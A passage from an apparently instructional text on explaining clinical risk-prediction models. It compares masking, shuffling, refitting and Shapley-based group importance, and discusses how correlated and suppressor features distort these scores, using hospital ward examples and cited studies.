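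Replacing inputs with their averages can also describe an impossible patient, such as one with a value of 0.3 for a chronic lung disease that is either present or absent. If the vital signs are masked for a patient with a very high lactate and notes about confusion, the network receives those inputs alongside the ward's average heart rate and blood pressure. The training data contained few patients like that, so training did little to determine the network's output for them. Part of the measured change may come from the unusual combination rather than the lost information.

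Many models of hospital records have a special value for "missing" that an analyst can use to replace removed inputs. Because staff order blood tests for patients who worry them, replacing the laboratory tests with "missing" removes the results and adds a false sign of good health. The analyst can reduce this problem by putting whether staff ordered each test in a separate group and masking only the results.

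*A scalable approach for developing clinical risk prediction applications in different hospitals* (Sun, Depraetere and colleagues, 2021) uses masking to explain models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at four German hospitals. The models were transformers, a type of network that weighs each entry in a record against all the others. The researchers trained a separate model for each condition at each hospital and masked nine feature groups one at a time. The table shows the smallest and largest fall in AUROC among the hospitals for four of the groups. A negative number means the model did slightly better without the group.

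| Group masked | Delirium | Sepsis | Acute kidney injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases from clinical notes | 0.042 to 0.139 | 0.011 to 0.023 | 0.003 to 0.018 |
| Laboratory results | 0.009 to 0.034 | 0.041 to 0.089 | 0.053 to 0.092 |
| Past diagnoses | 0.001 to 0.009 | −0.001 to 0.005 | 0.000 to 0.007 |
| Vital signs | 0.000 to 0.003 | 0.000 to 0.002 | −0.001 to 0.000 |

The main pattern is plausible because doctors diagnose kidney injury from blood tests, while delirium appears in behaviour that staff describe in words. For each condition, the same group of inputs ranked first at all four hospitals, which is stronger evidence than a result from one hospital.

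Masking all the vital signs barely changed the sepsis models, even though doctors who suspect sepsis check temperature, heart rate and breathing. One hospital had no vital signs in its data, and at the others only 40 to 71 per cent of the records used to train the sepsis models contained any, compared with more than 90 per cent for laboratory results. Removing values that were so often missing cannot affect a model much. The result applies to these models and records, and is not evidence that vital signs are unimportant in sepsis.

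Sun and colleagues measured these drops in performance on records as they stood at discharge, after removing entries that would have revealed the outcome. On the day of admission there are fewer notes, and the average AUROC for delirium was 0.82, compared with 0.95 at discharge. The ranking of groups could also be different on the day of admission, when a warning would be most useful.

### Shuffling

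Shuffling gives each test patient the group's values from another patient, chosen at random. The formula is

mean loss of f(G′, R) − mean loss of f(G, R)

where G′ is the other patient's set of values. The analyst repeats this with many random exchanges and averages the results.

Like masking, shuffling measures how much the trained model relies on the group, but nobody needs to invent replacement values. All the values in a group move together, so every shuffled set of vital signs came from a real patient, and the proportion of missing tests stays the same.

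The shuffled group may still conflict with the rest of the record. If nobody measured a patient's oxygen saturation, shuffling the nursing notes could give that patient three comments on oxygen readings. Au and colleagues warn that, when features depend on one another, shuffling tests a model on combinations that were rare or absent in its training data.

Chamma and colleagues use conditional permutation, which avoids many unrealistic combinations of values. A separate model first predicts the group's values from the patient's other features. If it predicts 24 breaths a minute for a patient who actually takes 26, the analyst keeps the 24 and swaps only the difference of 2 with another patient's. The score then measures what the group adds to the rest of the record, so a group that the model uses heavily can score close to zero.

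### Refitting

With refitting, the analyst trains a new model, g, on the remaining features and compares it with the original:

mean loss of g(R) − mean loss of f(G, R)

Retraining the model without a group of inputs estimates how much accuracy the hospital would lose if it stopped collecting those data. The new model never has the group as an input, so this method needs no invented or exchanged values. The estimate covers only predictive accuracy. If doctors stopped ordering blood tests, they would also treat patients differently, and the outcomes themselves would change.

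Refitting is a weak explanation because it describes a different model from the one in use. The ward's network may rely heavily on nurses' comments, even though a network trained without them would be almost as accurate using respiratory rate and lactate. Refitting would then give the comments a score near zero. That score is useful for planning data collection, but it would mislead a nurse who wants to know why the current system raised an alarm.

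The analyst also has to remove the group from every preprocessing step. If the developers used laboratory results to fill in missing vital signs, a model trained "without laboratory results" still contains some of their information. Settings such as the number of units or the strength of a penalty may need retuning too. Developers usually tune them for the full set of features, and a model trained on fewer features with the same settings may perform worse than it could.

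Researchers sometimes add groups of inputs to a basic model instead of removing them from a full one. In *ExBEHRT*, Rupp, Peter and Pattipaka (2023) started with BEHRT, a transformer that uses only a patient's diagnoses and age. They added sex, body mass index, smoking, procedures and types of laboratory test, and kept the number of layers the same. In 437,903 patients with cancer, the AUROC for death within six months of the first cancer diagnosis rose from 0.667 to 0.715. For readmission within 30 days after heart failure, it rose from 0.512, hardly better than chance, to 0.567. This comparison measures the combined value of the added groups but not how much each one contributed.

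A refitting study by Aladhadh (2026), *Explainable and High-Performance ECG-Informed Machine Learning and Deep Learning Framework*, separates the groups, but all 30,000 of its patients are simulated. The study generated 23 features for each patient, including summary measurements from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. It then used a formula to calculate each patient's cardiovascular risk from those same features and labelled the 8 per cent with the highest scores as high-risk.

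The average AUROC of the neural networks fell by 0.185 without demographic features, by 0.120 without clinical features and by 0.035 without ECG features. The falls for the other models were 0.190, 0.125 and 0.040, respectively.

These numbers don't measure how useful an ECG is for real patients. Age mattered most because the simulation's formula made it important, and Aladhadh acknowledges that the importance scores show only that the models recovered the structure of the simulation. The study also needs caution as a test of the method, because its reported AUROCs are inconsistent. It gives the networks an average of 0.905 before ablation, which is higher than any of the values it lists elsewhere for the four networks (0.85 to 0.90).

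### Keeping only one group

An analyst can also reverse the test and remove everything except one group. Au and colleagues describe a shuffling version and a refitting version. With shuffling, the score is

mean loss with all features shuffled − mean loss with all features shuffled except the group

With refitting, it is

mean loss of a model with no features − mean loss of a model trained on the group alone

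A model with no features gives every patient the same risk. On the ward this risk is 6 per cent, which gives a log loss of 0.227. If a network trained only on vital signs had a loss of 0.200, the vital signs would score 0.227 − 0.200 = 0.027. For the AUROC, the baseline is 0.5.

Refitting the model on one group of inputs alone suits a site that can afford only one source of data, such as a clinic with a blood pressure monitor but no laboratory. It also shows whether the group contains any information, which leaving the group out cannot show if other groups contain the same information.

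Jones and colleagues ran this test on a recurrent network that predicts sudden death, or a survived event such as a heart attack or stroke, within six months. The people in the study were aged 50 or over. The network reached an AUROC of 0.767 with all the features, and these were the results for each family of features alone:

| Family kept | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 0.701 |
| Age and sex | 0.673 |
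| Blood test results | 0.657 |
| History of major disease | 0.613 |
| Blood tests done, without results | 0.610 |
| Hospital diagnoses | 0.599 |

The network predicted better from age and sex alone than from 318 features about hospital stays. It also did better than chance when given only a record of which blood tests people had undergone, without the results. This is direct evidence that "missing" is not a neutral replacement value.

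The figures probably understate how well the network ranks people. Each is almost exactly the average of the sensitivity (the share of people with an event whom the model flagged) and the specificity (the share of people without one whom it did not flag). The AUROC formula gives this average when it is applied to yes-or-no predictions instead of risks.

This would explain an odd result in the same study. Adding the history of major disease to age, sex and diagnoses reduced the AUROC from 0.708 to 0.634. Sensitivity rose from 0.92 to 0.95 while specificity fell from 0.49 to 0.32, as happens when predicted risks rise past a fixed cut-off. The model may have ranked patients no worse than before.

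The tests can give quite different pictures of the same model. These are invented results for the ward's network, which has an AUROC of 0.80 with all four input groups.

| Group | Fall with masking | Fall with shuffling | Fall with refitting | AUROC of the group alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Laboratory tests | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| History | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
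| Nursing notes | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.70 |

A manager may want to know whether the alarm would get worse if a new form changed how nurses write notes. The relevant figure is 0.06, because the hospital would keep using the same network. If the manager is deciding whether the next version needs the notes at all, the relevant figure is 0.01. On their own, the notes predict almost as well as the vital signs, so the 0.01 does not mean that they hold no information.

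### Repeats and intervals

A fall of 0.01 in AUROC may be due to chance. With 180 deteriorations among the 3,000 test patients, the 95 per cent interval around an AUROC of 0.80 runs from about 0.76 to 0.84. The interval around a fall is usually narrower, because the same patients contribute to both AUROCs and a sample that happens to be easy to predict raises both.

To find that interval, the analyst draws 3,000 patients at random from the test set, allowing the same patient to appear more than once, then calculates the full and the ablated AUROC on this sample and records the difference. After 1,000 draws, the middle 95 per cent of the differences form the interval. If the inputs are ablated by shuffling, each draw should also use a new random shuffle.

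Refitting adds another source of random variation, because training starts from random weights and two networks trained on the same data differ a little. Suppose the analyst trains the ward's network five times with the nursing notes and five times without them, using a new division into training and test patients each time, and finds that removing the notes lowers performance by 0.004, 0.018, −0.003, 0.012 and 0.009. The average drop is 0.008, but in one of the five runs performance improves without the notes. An analyst who had done only one run could have concluded either that the notes are valuable or that they do harm.

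Au and colleagues use ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the patients into ten parts and uses each part once for testing and nine times for training. The ten results are not independent, because any two training sets share most of their patients. An interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow.

How much of the analysis to repeat depends on what is being explained. To explain the network used on the ward, the analyst should keep that network fixed and vary only the test patients and the random exchanges. To support a claim about what the hospital's data can predict, the analyst should also use new data splits and new training runs. Sun and colleagues give intervals for the AUROCs of their full models but not for the drops in AUROC, so the many drops below 0.002 are best treated as zero.

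### One patient at a time

None of these scores shows whether a group of inputs raises or lowers the predicted risk. If masking the laboratory tests lowers the AUROC by 0.04, the tests help the model separate patients who deteriorate from those who do not. Normal results may have lowered the predicted risk for most patients and abnormal results raised it for a few, but the 0.04 drop does not distinguish between these effects. The score also averages over all patients, so a group of features can score low and still be vital to the predictions for a few of them.

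A local version does have a direction. The analyst ablates the group for one patient and reports the change in that patient's risk:

local effect = f(G, R) − f(m, R)

A positive effect means that the model predicts a higher risk with the patient's own values than with the replacement values. The formula doesn't use the patient's outcome, so the hospital can calculate the effect while the patient is still on the ward.

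In the toy network, a patient with 26 breaths a minute and three comments has a risk of 50 per cent. Setting the comments to zero reduces the risk to 5 per cent, an effect of 45 percentage points. If the ward average were 0.5 comments, using that instead would give a risk of 8 per cent and an effect of 42 points, although no patient can have half a comment.

To apply shuffling to a single patient, the analyst replaces that patient's comments with those of many other patients in turn and averages the resulting risks. Suppose 70 per cent of patients have no comments, 15 per cent have one, 10 per cent have two and 5 per cent have three. The average risk is then 10 per cent and the effect is 40 points. A display should state the comparison, as it should state the reference patient for a linear model. A nurse can check a statement such as "Comments on oxygen readings: 45 points higher than with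 no comments".

Refitting is a poor basis for a local explanation because it compares two separately trained networks, whose predictions for the same patient can differ by several points through chance alone.

The German hospitals explained predictions for single patients differently, using an approach that Sun and colleagues based on LIME. LIME makes many partial copies of one patient's record, runs the network on each and fits a simple model to the results. The screen shows the ten most influential features next to where they appear in the record. This is more detailed than an effect for each group, and it lets a doctor go straight to the relevant note or blood test.

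### The order of removal

In the toy network, the respiratory rate also has an effect of 45 percentage points. Replacing 26 breaths a minute with 20 while keeping the three comments lowers the risk from 50 to 5 per cent. The two effects add up to 90 points, but removing both features together lowers the risk by only 45. Both are needed to raise the risk, so removing either one first causes the entire fall, and removing the other afterwards changes nothing.

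A display that removes groups one after another and lists each step would therefore depend on an arbitrary order. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by averaging over every possible order. Here there are two orders, and each feature gets 45 points in one and 0 in the other, so each one's share is about 23 points. The shares add up to the actual difference.

The same idea works for accuracy. Let v(S) be the accuracy that a set of groups, S, achieves, measured by either of the keep-only tests. The Shapley value of group G is

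sum over all sets S without G of: [s! × (k − 1 − s)! / k!] × [v(S and G) − v(S)]

where k is the number of groups, s is the number of groups in S, and the exclamation mark means a factorial, such as 3! = 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the groups in S come before G.

Suppose the ward had only vital signs and nursing notes, and the model's AUROC was 0.71 with vital signs alone, 0.70 with notes alone and 0.76 with both. Vital signs add 0.21 when they come first and 0.06 when they come second, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.135. Notes add 0.20 or 0.05, which average to 0.125. The two values sum to 0.26, the full gain over the chance AUROC of 0.50.

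The number of possible combinations doubles with each added group, so four groups have 16 and ten have 1,024. Refitting requires training a separate model for almost every combination. Au and colleagues suggest sampling some of the combinations when there are too many. They also prove that a group's Shapley value need not equal the sum of its features' Shapley values. The two can differ when three or more features from different groups act together, so an analyst should calculate the group values directly.

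A Shapley value is harder to act on than the simpler scores because it divides credit among the groups, which few decisions on a ward require. The 0.135 for vital signs is a fair share of the credit, not the accuracy the hospital would lose without them or have with them alone. For a hospital deciding which data to pay for first, Au and colleagues offer a more practical procedure. It starts with the best single group, keeps adding whichever group improves accuracy most, and stops when the improvement falls below a preset threshold.

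Viswanath and colleagues came close to a Shapley analysis with the ring data. They used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, but the calculation is the same for a neural network. Their model was built on records from 236 people who reported having diabetes and 282 who did not, and it reached an AUROC of 0.88 from 21 nights of data. They then retrained it on every combination of the five feature sets. For each set, they averaged the improvement from adding it to the 16 combinations that lacked it.

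The set of more elaborate temperature features, such as the difference between waking and sleeping temperature, raised the AUROC most, by 0.072 on average. The simpler temperature features added less. XGBoost's own importance scores instead ranked the lowest heart rate of the night and a measure of heart rate variability highest. Those scores measure how the finished model uses single features, whereas the AUROC averages compare models trained with and without a whole set.

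Each average gives all 16 additions equal weight, so it is not quite a Shapley value. In a Shapley value for five groups, adding a group to none of the others gets one fifth of the weight, and adding it to all four others gets another fifth. Here each of those cases gets one sixteenth. The five averages therefore need not add up to the model's full gain over chance of 0.38. They evidently fall short, since the largest is 0.072 and five times that is 0.36.

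The study's error bars cover the middle half of the 16 improvements. They show how much the value of a set depends on which other sets are already in the model, not the uncertainty from testing on only 103 people.

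## When inputs carry the same information

How much a feature adds to a model depends on which other features the model already has, because many entries in a patient's record overlap. Urea and creatinine are both waste products that the kidneys clear from the blood, so both rise when the kidneys fail. A patient who takes insulin almost always has diabetes. Doctors order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, so a lactate result often appears alongside signs of sepsis such as fever and a fast heart rate. Developers also create overlap when they give a model weight, height and the body mass index calculated from the two.

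Correlation measures how closely two features follow a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Correlated features seldom harm predictions for patients who resemble those in the training data. But they complicate explanations, because the model can get the same information from either feature and each explanation method divides the credit differently.

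### One example through every method

Suppose a numerical outcome, such as a severity score, equals x₁ + x₂ plus noise, where x₁ is urea and x₂ is creatinine. Both tests are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 (the variance is the square of the standard deviation), and their correlation is 0.9. The noise also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to either test.

The best model is x₁ + x₂, with a coefficient of 1 for each test. Its squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, is 1, all of it from noise. A model with no features predicts the average for everyone, so its error is the variance of the outcome, 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 + 1 = 4.8. Together, the two tests reduce the error by 3.8.

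Shuffling urea replaces x₁ with another patient's value and changes the prediction by the difference between the two values. The average square of that difference is 1 + 1 = 2, so the error rises by 2. Masking urea with its average of 0 changes the prediction by x₁ and raises the error by 1, and neither increase depends on how correlated the inputs are.

Refitting gives a very different answer. The model refitted without urea can estimate it from creatinine as 0.9x₂, which leaves an unexplained variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The new model is 1.9x₂, and its error is only 0.19 higher. Dropping both tests leaves the model with no features and raises the error by 3.8. A model with urea alone therefore removes 3.8 − 0.19 = 3.61 of that error.

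| What the analyst does | Change in error at correlation 0.9 | Change in error at correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle urea | 2 | 2 |
| Mask urea with its average | 1 | 1 |
| Drop urea and refit | 0.19 | 1 |
| Drop both tests and refit | 3.8 | 2 |
| Add urea to a model with no features | −3.61 | −1 |

Urea's shuffling score of 2 correctly measures how much worse the current model would do if the laboratory attached urea results to the wrong patients. But a manager who sees only that score could conclude that the hospital would lose a great deal of accuracy without the urea test. Adding the two tests' shuffling scores gives 4, which is more than the model gains from having both tests.

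Staff who see 0.19 could conclude that urea hardly matters. Creatinine also scores 0.19, so a hospital that trusted both figures might stop both tests, expecting to lose 0.38 but losing 3.8. Someone who sees only the 3.8 could insist on keeping both tests, although either one alone provides 3.61 of the 3.8.

*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines three of these quantities. Marginal importance is what a feature adds to a model that has no features, here 3.61. Conditional importance is what it adds to a model that already has all the others, here 0.19. The Shapley value averages what a feature adds over every order in which the features can be added, which gives each test 1.9, for a total of 3.8. The terms can be confusing because some statisticians also call ordinary shuffling marginal, meaning that it draws a feature's new value without regard to the other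 features.

The same contrast appears with more features. Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, study linear models in which every pair of features is equally correlated. They prove that shuffling a feature raises the squared error by

2 × coefficient² × variance of the feature

whatever the correlation, provided that the model has estimated its coefficients correctly. The increase from refitting shrinks as the features overlap more. With two features it is

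coefficient² × variance of the feature × (1 − correlation²)

which gives the 0.19. For larger numbers of features, their formula depends on a conjecture about how the remaining coefficients absorb the missing one. The conjecture fitted their simulations closely, but they did not prove it. They also explain why shuffling scores resemble coefficients while refitting scores resemble t-statistics, which are coefficients divided by their standard errors.

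### Coefficients that change from sample to sample

The true coefficients in the example are 1 and 1, but an analyst has to estimate them from a limited number of patients. The standard error, which is the typical size of the mistake, is roughly

square root of [noise variance / (number of patients × variance of the feature × (1 − R²))]

where R² is the share of the feature's variance that the other features can predict. Statisticians call 1/(1 − R²) the variance inflation factor. At a correlation of 0.9 the factor is 5.3, which makes the standard error 2.3 times as large as it would be without correlation. With 100 patients it is 0.23 instead of 0.10, so the estimate for urea could easily be 0.6 or 1.4.

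At a correlation of 0.99, the factor is 50 and the standard error of each coefficient is 0.71. About 8 per cent of samples would then give urea a negative coefficient, and another 8 per cent would give creatinine a negative coefficient. In a list of contributions from such a sample, staff would see one sign of kidney failure appearing to lower the risk. The sum of the two coefficients has a standard error of only 0.10 at either correlation, so the records give a good estimate of the total but a poor estimate of how it divides between the tests.

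*Development and temporal prospective validation of an interpretable machine learning model* reports such a change of sign in a model that identifies depressive symptoms in patients with flare-ups of chronic lung disease. The coefficient for quality of life was −0.91 in the first group of patients and 1.00 in a later group, although the researchers had used a ridge penalty to limit the problem. The variance inflation factor for quality of life rose from 1.03 to 3.93. When the researchers examined quality of life alone, its relationship with depression did not reverse.

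That factor was below both thresholds the study mentions, 5 and 10. *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers, a cross-sectional meta-research study* gives 10 as a rule of thumb but notes that values as low as 3 can indicate a problem. No single threshold can work for every study, because the standard error also depends on the number of patients. In the example, a factor of 10 would give a standard error of 0.32 with 100 patients but only 0.01 with 100,000.

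The variance inflation factor uses all the other features at once, so it also detects overlap that shows up in no single pair. *In Epigenomic Studies, Including Cell-Type Adjustments in Regression Models Can Introduce Multicollinearity* describes regressions that included the estimated proportions of six types of blood cell. The proportions should add up to 1, so any five nearly determine the sixth. Including them changed the direction of some associations. A hospital model that includes the percentage of each type of white cell could have the same problem.

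Unstable coefficients can also affect predictions when a patient's inputs don't rise and fall together as usual. The models x₁ + x₂ and 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ both predict 4 for a patient whose urea and creatinine are both 2. If urea is 2 but creatinine is 0, as may happen with bleeding in the gut, they predict 2 and 3. *Prediction equations of forced oscillation technique* reviews ten studies of normal values for a breathing test, none of which stated whether the researchers had checked for correlated inputs. Half used correlated inputs together, such as age, weight and height. The predicted value for the same patient could differ by 28 per cent between equations, partly because the equipment differed.

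Dropping one of the two tests makes the remaining coefficient more stable but changes what it means. Without creatinine, the coefficient for urea becomes 1.9, because it now reflects both tests. *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers* lists dropping a variable as one option, preferably guided by clinical knowledge, but *Regression with Highly Correlated Predictors* has the subtitle "Variable Omission Is Not the Solution". Omitting creatinine barely worsens the predictions here, but it becomes a problem when someone reads the 1.9 as describing urea alone.

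A penalty also determines how the coefficients are split between the tests, but without using evidence about which test matters. Ridge adds up squared coefficients, so splitting a total of 2 equally gives a penalty of 1² + 1² = 2, while assigning it all to one test gives 2² + 0² = 4. Ridge therefore pulls the coefficients of nearly identical tests towards the same value. The lasso adds up absolute values, so 1 + 1, 1.5 + 0.5 and 2 + 0 all give the same penalty, and small accidents of the training sample can determine the split.

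*Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) proves that the lasso tends to choose only one feature from a highly correlated group. Once one is in the model, the others explain little of the remaining variation, so features outside the group enter before them. How often this happens depends on the correlation and the penalty. The lasso may well keep two tests whose correlation is 0.9, but at 0.99 with 100 patients it will often keep only one.

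Counting how often the lasso keeps each feature across many resamples still underrates features that carry nearly the same information, because the selections are divided between them. Suppose the lasso keeps urea in 52 of 100 resamples, creatinine in 48 and sodium in 60. Sodium ranks first, even if the lasso kept one of the two kidney tests every time.

### Suppressor variables

A model can also give weight to a feature that has no relationship with the outcome. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a two-feature example:

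x₁ = signal + disturbance

x₂ = disturbance

The outcome is the signal, and the disturbance is unrelated to it, so x₂ alone doesn't help predict the outcome. Yet the best weights for x₁ and x₂ are 1 and −1, because x₁ − x₂ equals the signal. Here x₂ is a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the outcome that gets weight because it cancels noise in another feature.

The weights make the two features look equally important, and ablation does not correct that impression. If the signal and the disturbance each have a variance of 1, shuffling x₂ raises the squared error by 2. Dropping x₂ and refitting raises the error by 0.5, because the best remaining model is 0.5x₁. The Shapley value of x₂ is 0.25 out of a total of 1. Of these tests, only using x₂ alone gives it a score of zero.

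*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) covers a more general case, where the noise in two features is correlated but not identical. The suppressor still gets a non-zero score from its weight, from shuffling, and from setting its weight to zero without refitting. As in the two-test example, the score from shuffling is exactly twice the score from zeroing the weight.

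Haufe and colleagues give a clinical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A model that includes age can judge whether a reading is high for that patient. Suppose, using invented numbers, that expected systolic pressure is 100 + 0.5 × age, and each point above the expected level adds 0.05 to the log-odds. The coefficient is then 0.05 for blood pressure and −0.025 for age.

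Suppose a patient is 80 with a blood pressure of 150, and the reference patient is 40 with a blood pressure of 120. Blood pressure contributes 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 and age contributes −0.025 × 40 = −1.0. A nurse who sees these contributions listed separately could conclude that old age protects against the disease, and a doctor who knows that it doesn't could reject a sound model. Combining the two contributions into one line avoids both mistakes: "blood pressure 10 points above the level expected at this age: +0.5".

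The pneumonia models gave asthma a negative weight because patients with asthma died less often in those records. In this example, by contrast, the records contain no link between age and the disease.

One remedy, the pattern method, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output (their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations). In the signal example, the output is the signal itself, so x₁ scores 1 and the suppressor scores 0. Gjølbye and colleagues extend the method to non-linear models. They fit a simple linear model around one case, as LIME does, then calculate how each feature varies with that model's output among similar training cases. The extension gave fewer false positives than established methods on artificial images and on brain scans with artificial lesions, where the researchers knew the right answer. Neither dataset resembles a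 table of vital signs and blood tests.

The pattern method can make the opposite error, giving a high value to an input the model doesn't use. Suppose the lasso has dropped creatinine and left a model of 1.9x₁. Creatinine's covariance with the output is then 1.9 × 0.9 = 1.71, nearly as high as urea's 1.9.

### Shuffling and impossible patients

In the kidney example, shuffling gives exactly 2 because the linear formula x₁ + x₂ holds for any pair of values. A neural network learns only from the pairs in its training data, and shuffling produces many pairs absent from that data. The difference between the two rescaled tests has a standard deviation of 0.45 among real patients and 1.41 after shuffling. More than half of the shuffled patients fall outside the range that contains 95 per cent of real patients.

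Asking a model for predictions far from its training data is called extrapolation. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both pregnancy and sex. Shuffling pregnancy would test the model's predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

Hooker and Mentch measured the effect in simulated data with ten features whose true weights they knew. Five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. When no features were correlated, shuffling a neural network's inputs ranked the features correctly. They then gave two of the features with a weight of 1 a correlation of 0.9. Shuffling now ranked those two above the other three with the same weight, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. A linear model trained on the same data kept the right order.

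Another simulation used 100 networks trained on data in which one of two correlated features had no effect. The networks' predictions differed far more for combinations of values that were rare or absent in the data. Shuffling a correlated feature creates such combinations, so its score depends partly on how a particular network predicts where it had few or no patients to learn from. Two equally accurate networks could therefore give the same feature different scores.

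Conditional shuffling reduces this problem by exchanging only the part of a value that the other features cannot predict. For urea that part has a variance of 0.19, so the error rises by 2 × 0.19 = 0.38. At a correlation of 0.99 the error would rise by 0.04, although the coefficient would still be 1. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) shows that under squared error, half the conditional shuffling score measures the same quantity as refitting, so conditional shuffling also understates the importance of correlated features.

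*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) treats this understatement as just as serious a problem as extrapolation, whereas Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional shuffling or refitting. Zhu and Apley's method starts from records where a feature's value is already close, moves the value in small steps, and adds up the resulting changes in the prediction. The small steps keep the model's inputs near those of real patients. For an additive model such as x₁ + x₂, each test's score is the variance of its contribution, which is 1 at any correlation.

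Conditional shuffling can also produce impossible values. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two strongly correlated features that range from 0 to 1, in which some of the new values fall outside that range. In a hospital, a patient with a predicted creatinine of 60 could receive another patient's remainder of −80 and end up with −20. The paper's remedy is to convert each feature to a normal curve before the exchange and back afterwards, which keeps every value within the range found in the records.

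According to *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2026), exchanging remainders is valid when each feature equals a function of the others plus an independent error. Yes-or-no features do not meet this condition. For example, if the model of oxygen therapy predicts 0.3 for one patient and another patient's remainder is 0.9, adding them gives 1.2, although the feature can only be 0 or 1.

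*xplainfi* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, offers other ways to draw the new values, including decision trees that can handle features of mixed types. It also lets the analyst choose which features to hold fixed. For example, shuffling creatinine among patients of similar age and sex, without matching them on urea, avoids creating some implausible patients but still counts the information creatinine shares with urea towards creatinine's importance.

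Conditional shuffling has an advantage over refitting for testing whether a feature adds anything at all. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that a useless feature's score approaches zero if either the prediction model or the method of drawing new values is accurate. With refitting, the errors of two separately trained models have to cancel out for the score to approach zero.

### What grouping repairs

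Treating urea and creatinine as one group removes most of the disagreement between methods. Masking both tests raises the error by 3.8, as does refitting the model without them. Shuffling them together raises it by 7.6, twice as much. The combined contribution, x₁ + x₂, is stable from sample to sample even when the separate coefficients vary. Shuffling the pair together also avoids combining one patient's normal urea with another's extreme creatinine.

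In *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025) test grouping on real medical data. Their models add up a separate curve for each feature, plus some interactions. To score a group, they add its features' contributions for each patient, ignore the sign of the total, and average over all patients. If two features in a group push the prediction in opposite directions, as a suppressor and its partner do, their contributions offset each other before the averaging.

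One model identified depressive symptoms among 521 adolescents using data from 1,396 visits. The strongest single feature was emotional stability. The strongest group was life events and trauma, although only five of its features were among the top 20. Twelve of the group's features counted life events by type, such as whether they were chronic or controllable, and were highly correlated. A list of single features would not have shown how much the model relied on these features together.

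In the other case, a model predicted death within 90 days of a hip replacement for 105,336 patients in Pennsylvania. As a group, facts about the patient's neighbourhood, such as median income and the share of people living alone, were about eight times as important as race and more important than age and sex combined. Only roughly 300 patients (0.3 per cent) died, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Comparing a whole group with single features can also favour the group, because it has more measurements and may carry more information for that reason alone.

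Grouping does not help when inputs in different groups are correlated. Bosschieter and colleagues retrained the depression model on its most important groups, adding one at a time. With three of the nine groups, the AUROC was almost as high as with all nine. The other six had substantial importance scores but added little accuracy, because the first three already contained most of the same information.

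Different methods can also rank groups differently. Bosschieter and colleagues ranked tests of reasoning and memory third out of nine. These tests came fifth with group shuffling and seventh in an earlier study that used another shuffling method. All three rankings put life events and personality in the top two, so the top of the ranking is more believable than the middle.

The ward model's groups overlap as well. Nurses write comments about oxygen readings, so the nursing notes and the vital signs partly describe the same events. Age is in the history group and blood pressure is in the vital signs group, so grouping by clinical category leaves that suppressor in place. The analyst could keep merging groups until none were correlated, but on most wards that would put the whole record in a single group.

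### Checking for overlap

A simple check is to calculate the correlation between every pair of features and cluster the highly correlated ones. In *Prediction of opioid-related outcomes in a medicaid surgical population*, El Hajouji, Sun and colleagues (2023) clustered features from 96,974 surgical patients by Spearman correlation, which compares patients' ranks instead of the raw values. They kept one feature per cluster before ranking importance, explaining that a feature correlated with many others would otherwise get too low an importance score.

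The resulting list is shorter and more stable, but each name on it represents a cluster of inputs. A nurse who sees "creatinine" should be able to find out that it also represents urea. Group scores need the most care from the analyst when a cluster contains inputs from two clinical groups.

Correlations between features do not show how much of the shared information is useful for prediction. To measure that, the analyst can remove groups in pairs. Hooker and Mentch call removing or shuffling pairs together and then refitting the most reliable check they know of. Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, turn the idea into a score:

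score for A and B = loss of accuracy without A + loss without B − loss without both

For the two kidney tests the score is 0.19 + 0.19 − 3.8 = −3.42. Little and colleagues point out that important but correlated features have strongly negative scores, because removing one has little effect while the other remains. A positive score indicates an interaction, such as the one in the toy network, where a high risk required both fast breathing and comments. They prove that the score isolates the interaction when the model's formula splits into uncorrelated parts, and they provide confidence intervals for the score.

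That condition matters when features are correlated. In the suppressor example, removing x₁ lowers performance by 1, removing x₂ lowers it by 0.5 and removing both lowers it by 1, so the score is +0.5 even though the model is a subtraction with no interaction. A positive score can therefore mean that one feature is removing noise from another, and a score near zero can result from an interaction and an overlap that cancel out.

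On the ward, four groups make only six pairs. Suppose refitting without vital signs lowers the AUROC by 0.03, without nursing notes by 0.01, and without both by 0.08. The score is −0.04, so the two groups share useful information, and the 0.01 drop greatly understates how useful the notes are. If removing laboratory tests and history lowers the AUROC by 0.03 and 0.02 separately and by 0.04 together, their score is +0.01, which could easily be chance.

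To check whether a ranking is stable, the analyst can resample the training patients many times, retrain the model on each sample and record each coefficient or group score. If the coefficients for urea and creatinine vary widely while their sum hardly changes, the analyst should report only the sum. If vital signs and laboratory tests swap ranks in 40 of 100 repeats, the analyst should report them as tied.

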